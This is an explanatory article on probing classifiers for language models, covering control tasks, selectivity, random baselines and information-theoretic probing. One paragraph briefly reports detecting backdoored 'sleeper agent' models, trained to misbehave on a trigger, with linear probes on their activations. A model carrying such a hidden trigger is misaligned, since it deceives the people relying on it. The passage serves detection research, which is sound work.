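# Do probing classifiers reveal what language models encode, or do they learn the task themselves?

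## What a probe is, and why its accuracy can be read in two ways

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model to predict some property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Training changes only the probe, not the language model. Researchers treat the probe's accuracy on new sentences as evidence about what the activations contain. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, described probing as a prominent method for analysing neural models of language and reviewed its shortcomings. The shortcoming at issue here is that the probe learns from labelled examples, so it might score well because the examples taught it the task.

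### Models, layers and heads

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Its developers train it to predict missing or upcoming words in a large corpus, adjusting its weights to improve the predictions. This training uses no grammatical labels. A "pretrained" model has completed this training before anyone uses it for a more specific task.

The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Layer 0 looks up a stored vector for each vocabulary entry. Each later layer computes a new vector for each token, using information from the surrounding tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is its *representation* at that layer. Linguists call the vocabulary entry "running" a word type and each occurrence of "running" in a text a word token. All tokens of a type have the same vector at layer 0, but their vectors vary with context from layer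 1 onwards.

Three models recur in this literature. ELMo (2018) is a two-layer LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sentence word by word, updating a vector as it goes. ELMo does this once in each direction. BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) are transformers. Each transformer layer contains several parallel *attention heads*. For every token, a head computes how much weight to give to other tokens and copies a weighted mixture of their content to that token. Only the heads move information from one position to another.

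BERT learned to fill in masked words, and its attention heads draw on tokens on both sides of a given token. GPT-2 learned to predict the next token, so its heads draw only on the token itself and those before it. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang et al., 2025) places GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 in the same left-to-right family. This difference affects what a probe can detect. In "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", the word "that" introduces a clause, but if the sentence ended at "that", the word would be a pronoun. BERT's representation of "that" can reflect the later words that settle which it is, but GPT-2's cannot.

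### Training a probe on one sentence

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, illustrate part-of-speech tagging with the sentence "Soon she was running the office". The correct tags are adverb, pronoun, past-tense verb, *-ing* verb, determiner, noun. Suppose the model under study is ELMo, whose vectors hold 1,024 numbers each, and the labels are the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, a corpus of newspaper text that linguists annotated by hand. Training then goes like this:

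1. The researcher freezes ELMo's weights, runs the sentence through it, and stores the six vectors that one chosen layer produces.
2. Each vector goes into the probe with its correct tag as the target. The vector for "running" comes with "*-ing* verb".
3. The probe outputs a probability for each of the 45 tags. At the start these are close to arbitrary.
4. The training algorithm nudges the probe's weights so that the correct tag becomes more probable. The correction stops at the probe and never reaches ELMo.
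5. After many sentences, the researcher stops training and counts how many tokens the probe tags correctly in sentences it has never had as training examples.

Step 3 depends on the type of probe. A linear probe computes softmax(Ah + b), where h is the representation, A is a table of weights with one row per tag, and b is a list of 45 constants. Each tag's score is a weighted sum of the 1,024 numbers in h plus a constant, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. This probe has about 46,000 trainable weights.

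An MLP probe adds a hidden layer between its input and output, computing softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)), where g replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden units let the probe respond to combinations of features, such as two that indicate a noun only when they occur together. With 1,000 hidden units, a common setting, the probe has over a million weights, which gives it a lot of room to store information.

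### Edge probing and the five tasks

Part of speech belongs to a single word, but much of grammar concerns phrases and the relations between them. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, a single format that covers both. Each example consists of a sentence, one or two spans (stretches of consecutive tokens), and a label. The probe is given the spans and only has to predict the label, which is easier than finding the spans. It pools the representations inside each span into one vector, joins the two vectors if there are two spans, and feeds the result to an MLP. The probe has no access to representations outside the spans, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must have come through the model.

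Tenney and colleagues used eight tasks. Five of them, all with labels from the OntoNotes corpus, became a standard set. The Disney sentence gives an example of each. The last two columns show F1 scores for probes on ELMo's context-free word vectors and on the full model. F1 is scored out of 100 and penalises both wrong labels and missed ones.

| Task | Span or spans | Label | Word vectors only | Full ELMo |
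|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "brand" | noun | 90.4 | 96.7 |
| Constituents (type of phrase) | "is a global brand" | verb phrase | 69.1 | 84.6 |
| Named entities | "Disney" | organization | 92.0 | 95.6 |
| Semantic roles (who does what to whom) | "is"; "The important thing about Disney" | ARG1, a numbered role of the verb | 74.1 | 90.1 |
| Coreference (same referent or not) | "Disney"; "it" | true | 75.3 | 84.0 |

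Context helps a great deal with phrases and roles. For part of speech and named entities, probes achieved most of their score using word representations that contained no information from neighbouring words.

### Two readings of a high score

Say a probe tags 97% of words correctly. On one reading, the language model worked out parts of speech in the course of its own training, and the probe reads them off. On the other, the representation merely identifies the words, and the probe worked out parts of speech from its tens of thousands of labelled sentences. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, posed the question in these terms and explained why the accuracy figure alone cannot answer it. If a representation loses no information about the input, then a probe that is flexible enough, and has enough labelled examples, can be taught whatever task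 the researcher likes. (Their control tasks, which give each word type a random label, are a way of measuring how much a probe can learn unaided.)

A toy case illustrates the second reading. Each word type has a fixed vector of random numbers, which contains no grammatical information, and a probe is trained to tag parts of speech on the sentence "Soon she was running the office". The probe in effect learns a lookup table: *soon* is an adverb, *she* a pronoun, *was* a past-tense verb, *running* an *-ing* verb, *the* a determiner, *office* a noun. On "Soon the office was running", it tags all five words correctly. On "the running of the office", it gets two wrong, because "running" is a noun here and the table has no entry for "of". It still tags eight of the ten tokens correctly, using random vectors and one training sentence. With a realistic amount of training data, most of the missing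 entries get filled in, and ambiguous words account for a larger share of the errors.

Zhang and Bowman found that a table giving each word its most frequent tag in the training data scored 89.9% on the Penn Treebank. A probe on random, untrained word vectors scored 90.1% to 90.2%, so it had evidently learned about the same table. Therefore, only about seven points of the 97% probe's accuracy could be evidence about grammar in context.

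### The random-model baseline

Even those seven points are not all due to the model. Zhang and Bowman compared training objectives by training LSTMs to translate English into German, predict the next word, predict a neighbouring sentence, or reproduce their input, on between 1 and 63 million sentences. As a baseline, they added an LSTM with random weights that they never trained. They then trained the same MLP probe, with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, on top of each frozen network. The table shows part-of-speech accuracy, in per cent, for the untrained network's first layer and for the better layer of a language model trained in both directions on 63 million sentences.

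| Labelled data for the probe | Most frequent tag per word | Untrained LSTM | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9 | 93.7–93.8 | 96.9 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5–90.6 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

When the probe was trained on all the labelled data, its accuracy on an untrained network was within about three points of its accuracy on the best network, and higher than on any network trained to reproduce its input. Random weights mix a word with its neighbours, but they do so consistently, and the result still depends on which words went in. Zhang and Bowman hypothesised that the probe recovers the neighbouring words and memorises which configurations go with which tags. On this account, the probe is still a lookup table, but it has entries for short sequences as well as single words, so it can handle some of the ambiguous cases.

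They tested this by training probes to identify, from one hidden state, the word a certain number of positions away. Probes on untrained networks did better at this than probes on any of the trained ones. The untrained networks' hidden states therefore held the information about neighbouring words that a probe could use for memorising, and the trained networks' lead in tagging cannot come from a better record of those words.

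But memorising needs many examples. When the probe was trained on only 1% of the labelled sentences (roughly 400), its accuracy on the untrained network fell by 19 points, to below that of the simple word table, while its accuracy on the trained language model fell by two points. The first layers of the networks trained to reproduce their input had all scored below the untrained network, but now they all scored above it. Which of two representations scores higher on a grammar probe can therefore depend on how many labelled sentences the probe is trained on.

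The random-model baseline became a standard check, but subtracting 93.8 from 96.9 does not give a precise measure of what the trained model has learned. The untrained network keeps word identities better than the trained one does, so a probe on the trained model may rely much less on memory than the baseline suggests. The gap also varies with the task. On supertagging, where 1,327 finer labels specify how each word combines with its neighbours, the untrained network scored about 85% and the trained language model 93%.

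It also varies with the network. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) randomly reset the weights of GPT-2 and gave an MLP probe one pass through the training data. The probe scored 48% on part of speech, against 94% on the pretrained model and 13% for always guessing the most common tag. Tenney and colleagues kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised everything above them. They found that the learned weights accounted for over 70% of the full model's gain over word vectors alone. The untrained architecture accounted for the rest, which is still a sizeable share.

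*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that the problem persists. It is named after a neuroscience experiment in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in the brain scan of a dead salmon. The paper gives a similar example from probing, in which a simple probe on a randomly initialised BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. It recommends treating the random network as a formal null hypothesis, and reports that this removes some false discoveries in probing and makes many of the remaining effects much smaller.

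### Three meanings of "encode"

A good deal of the dispute over probes comes from the verb "encode", which different authors use for different claims.

The weakest claim is that the information is *present*, meaning that some classifier could recover the property from the representation given enough labelled data. Untrained networks easily meet this standard, and so does the plain text of the sentence, since a linguist can tag it. If "encode" means only this, then probably any language model that preserves the words of its input encodes the property.

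One can ask instead whether the information is *easy to extract*, so that a small probe or a few hundred examples would be enough. The trained and untrained LSTMs differed in this respect. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) holds that a probe measures ease of decoding, whereas an ordinary classifier is built just to perform well. But ease has no natural unit. It could mean the size of the probe, the number of examples, or some combination, and these measures may disagree.

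Another claim is that the model *uses* the information, meaning that its predictions would change if the information were removed. Probe accuracy is not direct evidence of this, because training and testing a probe never involve the model's output. Testing for use requires an intervention, such as deleting the information and checking whether the predictions change. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that a representation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. They also warn against concluding from a low score that a property is absent, since the probe may have been too weak to find it.

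### How widely researchers use probes now

Barez and colleagues rank probes among the most widely used tools for analysing neural representations, and probes are now used for much more than studying grammar. One example they give is a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. A simple linear detector on the activations ranked triggered inputs above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time. Such a detector only needs the information to be present in the activations and easy to extract.

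Probing has become less popular in the study of grammar, where the method developed. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers. They counted 27 probing studies of BERT-like models in 2022 and 11 in 2023, and suspect the number fell because researchers were becoming more aware of the method's limits. Only 19% of all 337 articles reported intervening on a model to see what information it uses.

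Of the 147 probing studies whose outcomes were coded, 85% reported that the probe recovered syntactic information. Publication bias probably explains some of that. Users of probes should worry more that the success rate varies so little from one grammatical phenomenon to another. Behavioural tests of the models show clear differences, with subject-verb agreement much easier than negation.

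## The case for restricting the probe: control tasks and selectivity

One way to deal with the ambiguity of a high score is to limit what the probe can learn. If a probe is too simple to work out parts of speech by itself, its accuracy must come more from the representation. But it is hard to know when a probe is simple enough, and Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to try to measure this.

### The argument for simple probes

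The argument began with image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a linear classifier to each layer of several image networks. They compared these probes to thermometers that measure the network at many points without affecting it.

Alain and Bengio's case for linear probes starts from information theory. Each layer computes its output from the layer below, so it can lose information about the image but can't add any. The raw pixels therefore contain at least as much information about the image as any later layer. Yet linear probes improved with depth. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe on the input pixels misclassified 99% of the validation images, while a probe on the last block misclassified 31%. The later layers had put the information into a form that a linear probe could use more easily. Alain and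 Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a hexadecimal printout of the same scene. The printout contains more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph.

A classification network ends in a linear classifier, so a linear probe on an earlier layer measures how close that layer comes to what the final classifier needs. Linear probes also train reliably. The training problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum, and a low score is unlikely to come from an unlucky run. But Alain and Bengio warned that even a linear probe might fit random labels if it has too many input features, which would make its readings meaningless. They suggested reducing the number of features.

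To test whether probes were learning the task themselves, Hewitt and Liang trained them on random labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising. In their view, a probe's results depend on its own ability to learn as well as on the representations it is given. They considered a good probe to be *selective*, meaning that it does well on the linguistic task and badly on the random labels.

### Building a control task

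A control task uses the same sentences and the same set of labels as a linguistic task, but it assigns the labels at random. For part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, the procedure is:

1. List every word type in the corpus.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each type. Hewitt and Liang drew tags in proportion to their frequency in the corpus, so the control labels had about the same mix as the real ones. Say "running" draws adverb and "office" draws pronoun.
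3. Relabel the corpus. Every token of "running" is now an adverb, in "she was running the office" and in "the running of the office" alike.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on the relabelled training sentences, and measure its accuracy on relabelled sentences outside the training set.
5. Subtract this accuracy from the probe's accuracy on the real tags. The difference is its selectivity.

Hewitt and Liang set two requirements for a control task, structure and randomness. Structure means that the word type alone determines the label, so a probe can apply what it memorised to new sentences and score far above chance. Randomness means that each type's label is drawn independently. The label of "office" then gives no clue to the label of "desk", even though both are nouns, so the probe has to memorise each word's label separately.

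Control accuracy has a ceiling because a probe can't learn the random label of a word that was missing from its training data. At best, it labels every word seen in training correctly and performs at chance on the rest. If 95 of every 100 test tokens are words seen in training, the ceiling is slightly above 95%.

In a control task, the probe needs only the word's identity from the representation. Control accuracy therefore depends on both how much the probe can memorise and how easily it can tell words apart in that representation.

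Dependency edge prediction requires a different kind of control task. In the real task, the probe must identify each word's parent, the word on which it depends grammatically. In "Soon she was running the office", the parent of "she" is "running" and the parent of "the" is "office". Each label is a position in the sentence, and assigning each word type a fixed random position wouldn't work because a six-word sentence has no position 14. Hewitt and Liang instead randomly assigned each type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word. If "she" is assigned the first-word rule, its parent is "Soon" in this sentence and whichever word comes first in any other.

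### The experiment on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo's first layer, using 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank. For parts of speech, they compared a linear probe with MLP probes that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. For dependency edges, the simplest probe was bilinear, which scores a candidate parent by multiplying the two words' representations with a matrix of weights.

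The table gives accuracies as percentages. In the dropout rows, training randomly switched off 40% of the probe's inputs and hidden units at each step, a common way to reduce overfitting. For the tuned rows, Hewitt and Liang chose settings by hand to raise selectivity without losing much accuracy.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity | Dependency edges | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
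| Linear / bilinear, default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One-layer MLP, default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two-layer MLP, default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Linear / bilinear, dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| One-layer MLP, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| Two-layer MLP, dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
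| Linear / bilinear, tuned | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| One-layer MLP, tuned | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Two-layer MLP, tuned | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

The default one-layer MLP beats the default linear probe by only a tenth of a point on part-of-speech tagging, but by more than 21 points on the control task, where it could memorise an arbitrary tag for almost every word in its data. Hewitt and Liang suggest that its tiny lead on the real task may come from this extra capacity and not from anything in ELMo.

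Low selectivity shows only that a probe *could* have relied on memory. A table of each word's most frequent tag gets only 89.9% on this corpus, so a probe that scores 97.3% must also be using context, but the score doesn't show how much it relies on each. The linear probe could also have relied on memory, since it learned random tags for 71% of tokens.

The dependency results are worse for every default probe. The one-layer MLP learned the random attachment rules slightly better than the real grammar. There are only three rules to choose from, so they are presumably easier to memorise than 45 tags. Even a bilinear probe has about a million weights, roughly as many as the MLP.

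Dropout made the linear and bilinear probes more selective, but it made both part-of-speech MLPs less selective. One likely reason is that dropout discourages a probe from learning patterns that hold only in its training sentences. Memorised word labels also hold in new sentences, because the control task always gives a word the same label. Hewitt and Liang therefore warn that it isn't enough to adjust a probe to close the gap between training and test accuracy, as researchers usually do.

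Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better. It lowered the one-layer MLP's accuracy by a tenth of a point on real tags and 12 points on random ones. Hewitt and Liang also forced the tuned linear probe to pass everything through ten intermediate numbers, so the two probes have nearly the same number of weights, about 10,700. But the MLP's control accuracy is 80.6%, while the linear probe's is 64.0%. The non-linear step alone therefore added about 17 points of memorisation, which counting weights would miss.

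Two other restrictions sometimes raised selectivity. Training on fewer sentences did so for parts of speech, since the real tags take fewer examples to learn than random ones, but it badly hurt accuracy on dependency edges. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, raised selectivity at the right strength. No method worked across a broad range of settings, so finding a selective MLP requires searching through them. Linear and bilinear probes were fairly selective without such a search, which is Hewitt and Liang's main practical argument for using them.

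They also compared the errors of ten default MLP probes and ten default linear probes trained on part-of-speech tagging. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment". But they often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the annotators had marked it as singular. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that the MLP detects "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combines them, which a linear probe is less able to do. If so, the MLP constructed the distinction itself, and it would be a mistake to read the result as a fact about ELMo.

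### Comparing layers

Researchers often probe several layers of a model to find out where it represents a property best. Several studies had found higher part-of-speech accuracy on ELMo's first layer than on its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks, and added an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's context-free word vectors. These are the results for the linear probe:

| Representation | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity |
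|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes on layer 1 are 0.6 points more accurate than probes on layer 2, but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang infer that layer 1's advantage in accuracy may have little to do with grammar. A word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech, and layer 1 is closer to the word vectors, so a probe can identify words more easily there. On this reading, probes on layer 2 reach nearly the same accuracy with less help from word identity, so they must rely more on something ELMo computed.

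Probing layer 2 gives barely higher accuracy than probing the untrained network (96.6 against 96.3), and with an MLP probe the accuracy is slightly lower (97.0 against 97.1). A researcher who used only this random-model baseline might conclude that layer 2 had learned nothing about parts of speech. But the selectivity gap of 11 points suggests that the probe on layer 2 and the probe on the untrained network reach similar accuracy by different means.

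Still, the higher selectivity of layer 2 comes entirely from its lower control accuracy. A layer would also become more selective if it discarded word identity without gaining any grammatical information. Hewitt and Liang offer their account as an alternative hypothesis and leave open which layer represents parts of speech better. The pattern is also less clear for dependency edges, where the bilinear probe's selectivity was 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2.

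### Information that is not stored linearly

Training does not require a model to store grammatical information in a form that a linear probe can read. According to Alain and Bengio, training directly pushes the last layer to be linearly readable, while any such readability in the intermediate layers is a by-product. A low score from a linear probe may therefore reflect the probe's limits rather than the model's.

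Hewitt and Liang found some evidence for this objection. Among the tuned dependency probes, the two-layer MLP reached 92.8% and the bilinear probe 91.0%. They concluded that a bilinear function cannot extract some information about syntactic trees. As a compromise, they suggest using an MLP where the task seems to need one, but choosing its settings for selectivity.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. The one-layer MLP beat the bilinear probe by more than three points under default settings, but fell half a point behind after tuning. Only the two-layer MLP kept a lead, of 1.8 points, and it also had the highest control-task accuracy of the tuned probes, 89.8%, which means it had the most capacity to memorise. Its lead could come from non-linear information in ELMo or from memorisation, and selectivity can't show which.

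Researchers probably have to check case by case whether an MLP finds more than a linear probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) made this check on models trained for formal tasks such as bracket matching. The MLP did slightly better on properties that the linear probe already read well (0.969 against 0.961 in one transformer layer). It recovered nothing more when the linear probe did poorly, and usually scored lower (for example, 0.525 against 0.560).

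Some critics call the choice between a model that encodes the task and a probe that learns it a false dichotomy. Others point out that one-hot vectors, which only identify the word, can beat BERT under very simple probes.

### What a selectivity score depends on

Selectivity is the difference between scores on two tasks, so it also depends on how hard each task is. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used selectivity to track 12 properties through the training of two Pythia models. For two of the properties, the length of a word's dependency link and its depth in the sentence's tree, selectivity was negative at every checkpoint. The control task was easier in these cases because its labels require only the word's identity, which a linear probe can read off easily, whereas both properties depend heavily on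 context.

The probes' selectivity on these two properties nevertheless rose steadily as the models trained, which suggests that the models were learning something relevant. A negative score therefore does not prove that a property is missing. Wang and colleagues also found that control scores hardly changed over training, so for many tasks the selectivity curve was lower than the plain accuracy curve but had nearly the same shape.

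How researchers train the control probe also matters. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer MLP on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. It scored 96% on parts of speech and 63% on the control task, a selectivity of 33, which is about seven times what Hewitt and Liang's default MLP achieved on ELMo. But Starace and colleagues trained the control probe for only as many steps as the real task took, and random labels take longer to learn. They also used a different treebank, with 17 tags instead of 45, so RoBERTa may not account for the whole difference.

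Some researchers instead prevent memorisation through their choice of data. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) probed models for the number of times a letter occurs in a word, using different words for training and testing. Memorising the training words wouldn't help a probe on this test, so they saw no need for a control task. But the probe could still have learned a general rule for the task from its labelled examples.

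Wang and colleagues combined control tasks with separate training and test items when they probed for word-sequence statistics. The control probes therefore had no way to predict the test labels and scored below zero on the measure of fit. Subtracting these negative scores made selectivity higher than the real probes' scores.

### Controls for other shortcuts

Recent studies have applied control tasks to new languages and to topics well beyond grammar. In the study closest to the original, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a part-of-speech control task for Swahili, Igbo, Hausa, Luganda, isiXhosa and Naija Pidgin. They gave each word a random tag, as Hewitt and Liang had, and trained MLP probes with 50 hidden units on every layer of seven multilingual models. Selectivity was positive in all layers for every language except Igbo, and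 it peaked in the middle-to-late layers.

Aduah and Meyer attribute the Igbo result to the small share of related languages in the models' training data. That is plausible, as part-of-speech taggers also do worst on Igbo, but the same score could arise if Igbo words were unusually easy to memorise. Assigning a random label to each word type doesn't suit named entities, which can span several words, or news topics, which belong to whole texts, so for those tasks they used baselines with random weights instead.

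A probe can also exploit shortcuts other than word identity, such as a token's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They copied the representations of tokens in the chain, one at a time, into a second run where the model had to answer immediately. Some copies led the model to the correct answer, and a linear probe had to predict which ones would. Copies of early tokens led to the correct answer more often than copies of late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a token's position.

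Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore built two controls around position. Their *origin control* gives every token at a given position the same random label, so position replaces word type from the original design. Their *within-position control* shuffles the real labels among tokens at the same position, so a probe can learn only the true success rate at each position. They measured probe performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The figures are averages over 25 reasoning tasks.

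| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

In the within-position control, a probe that uses only success rates by position scores just slightly above chance. The real probe beat this control on all 25 tasks in both models, though the margin was negligible for Qwen on causal judgement questions, where the real probe was itself barely above chance, at 0.524.

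Other recent controls randomise the label of each example separately. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for a probe that sorts activations into three classes, according to the state of the evidence a model has retrieved. Accuracy had ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across models, and it fell to an average of 0.332, which is chance. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each question in a visual benchmark a random answer letter. These controls lack the structure that Hewitt and Liang required. If the test examples are new and their labels are random, even a probe that memorised all its training data would score at chance. Such a control can expose a leak between training and test data, but it can't show that a probe is selective in Hewitt and Liang's sense.

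*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) aims to detect benchmark contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training. A probe that separates suspect questions from fresh ones might be detecting familiarity, but it might also be detecting a difference in the text itself, in topic or style. Braun therefore requires both a random-label control and the best possible classifier built from surface features, including word content, character sequences, text length, and the probabilities that an independent model assigns to the text.

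Subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's, much as selectivity subtracts control accuracy, can produce false alarms. When Braun tested this method on simulated data with no contamination, the false alarm rate rose from 3% with 96 surface features to 99% with 1,200. The larger feature set was harder to learn from, so the surface classifier did worse and the probe looked better by comparison.

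Braun's revised method measures how accuracy changes from layer to layer and compares that pattern with the patterns for two groups of uncontaminated questions. It detected no contamination in real models, including some that their developers had contaminated on purpose. One result had looked significant (p = 0.0075), but p rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for uncertainty in the correction.

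## The case for the most accurate probe: probing as measuring information

Hewitt and Liang wanted probes that memorise badly. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) gave nearly the opposite advice in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, recommending the best-performing probe available, however complex it is. People who use probes usually ask, informally, how much a representation encodes about a property. Pimentel and colleagues defined this amount as the mutual information between the representation and the property, and their advice follows from that definition.

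### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. Let T be the tag of a word picked at random from a corpus, and let p(t) be the share of words with tag t. The entropy of T is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t).

Eight equally common tags have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions can identify any one of them. If some tags are more common than others, guessing gets easier and the entropy falls. The 16 tags in the English treebank that Pimentel and colleagues used have an entropy of 3.61 bits, compared with 4 bits for 16 equally common tags.

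The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the uncertainty about the tag that remains, on average, for someone who has the word's representation R. If R revealed only the word type, "the" would leave no uncertainty, while "running" would leave some, since it can be a noun or a verb. Mutual information is the difference between the two entropies:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

This definition assumes an ideal reader who knows the true probability of every tag given every possible representation. It sets no limit on the computation or training data needed to work out those probabilities.

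### Why a better probe gives a better estimate

Researchers don't know the true probabilities, so they can't calculate H(T | R) directly. But a probe produces its own probabilities, q(t | r), which researchers can score on new sentences. For each word, they compute −log₂ of the probability the probe gave to the correct tag. A probability of one half gives 1 bit, and a quarter gives 2 bits. The average over all the words is the probe's cross-entropy.

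For any single word, −log₂ q equals −log₂ p plus log₂(p/q), where p is the true probability. Averaged over all words, the first term is the conditional entropy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones:

cross-entropy = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q).

The KL divergence is never negative, so the cross-entropy is never smaller than the conditional entropy. It follows that

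I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy.

Suppose the tags have an entropy of 3.0 bits and a probe reaches a cross-entropy of 0.6 bits. The representation then contains at least 2.4 bits of information about the tag. A better probe reaches 0.3 bits, which raises the bound to 2.7. Both bounds are correct, but the second is tighter. If the true conditional entropy were 0.2 bits, the mutual information would be 2.8 bits, and the two bounds would fall short by 0.4 and 0.1 bits. Each gap is the average KL divergence between the true distribution of tags given the representation and the probe's predicted distribution.

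Sampling error aside, no probe can overestimate the information, however many weights it has. A probe that only memorised its training sentences would do badly on new ones and give a loose bound. On this definition, choosing a weaker probe gives a worse estimate.

### The "false dichotomy"

Hewitt and Liang asked whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues called this a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn to predict tags from a representation only if the representation contains information about the tags, and training the probe measures how much.

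The probe that memorised a lookup table was given random word vectors. These vectors identify the words, and a word's identity removes most of the uncertainty about its tag, so the mutual information between vectors and tags is high even though no language model produced the vectors. Anyone who finds that answer unsatisfying probably means something other than mutual information by "encode".

Pimentel and colleagues also objected to the design of control tasks. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context, but a control task gives it the same label everywhere. The best way to solve such a task is to memorise each word's label, so choosing probes for their selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues saw no reason to penalise memorisation, since people also have to memorise words to learn a language.

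They also responded to the "Systems" example, where an MLP probe mistook a singular proper noun for a plural one. They argued that more complex probes are more accurate overall, so simple probes should mislead researchers more often. This argument is weak for part-of-speech tagging on ELMo, where the MLP and linear probes were almost equally accurate.

### BERT's output contains no more than the sentence

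The second result in the paper is stranger, and it undercuts the first. It rests on the data-processing inequality, which states that computing something from data cannot add information about anything else:

I(T; f(R)) ≤ I(T; R) for any function f.

BERT computes its representations only from the sentence S, so they can't contain more information about the tags than S does. Alain and Bengio had applied the same principle to image networks.

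Pimentel and colleagues then assumed that BERT never produces the same vector for two different tokens in context. Given that assumption, one could in principle recover the sentence from BERT's output. The recovery is also a computation, so the inequality applies in the other direction as well, and the sentence cannot contain more information than the output. The two amounts must be equal:

I(T; BERT(S)) = I(T; S).

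A perfect probe on BERT would therefore measure how much English sentences reveal about parts of speech. It would give the same number for any other model, good or bad, that represents different inputs differently. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that, under their own definition, looking for syntax in contextual representations is "nonsensical", because the answer is available before anyone trains a probe.

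They briefly defended the uniqueness assumption by arguing that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so two vectors are vanishingly unlikely to be identical. They ignored the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in left-to-right transformers, different prompts give different last-token representations with probability one. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same representation. They also built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from a layer's activations. Rounding the activations to a few values (quantization) can break the guarantee, and the proof does not cover BERT, whose attention runs in both directions.

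That proof holds for randomly initialised weights as well as trained ones, so an untrained transformer contains as much information about grammar as a trained one when measured by mutual information. In a left-to-right model, a token's vector identifies only the text up to that token, as with "that" in the Disney sentence. The full sequence of vectors still identifies the sentence, but one vector may contain less information about its token's tag than the whole sentence does.

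### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline, and they proposed control functions. Hewitt and Liang's control task keeps the representation and replaces the labels. A control function c keeps the labels and replaces the representation with a version that lacks something. The versions in the paper remove context: they map the contextual vector back to its word type and then look up a fixed vector for that word. The *gain* is the information that this step removes:

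G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)).

Because c(R) is computed from R, the true gain is never negative. It equals the conditional mutual information I(T; R | c(R)), which is the information R adds about T when c(R) is already known.

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that the earlier problem also applies here. With perfect probes, the gain is how much information a sentence provides about a word's tag beyond what the word itself provides. This is an interesting fact about a language, but it does not measure anything about BERT.

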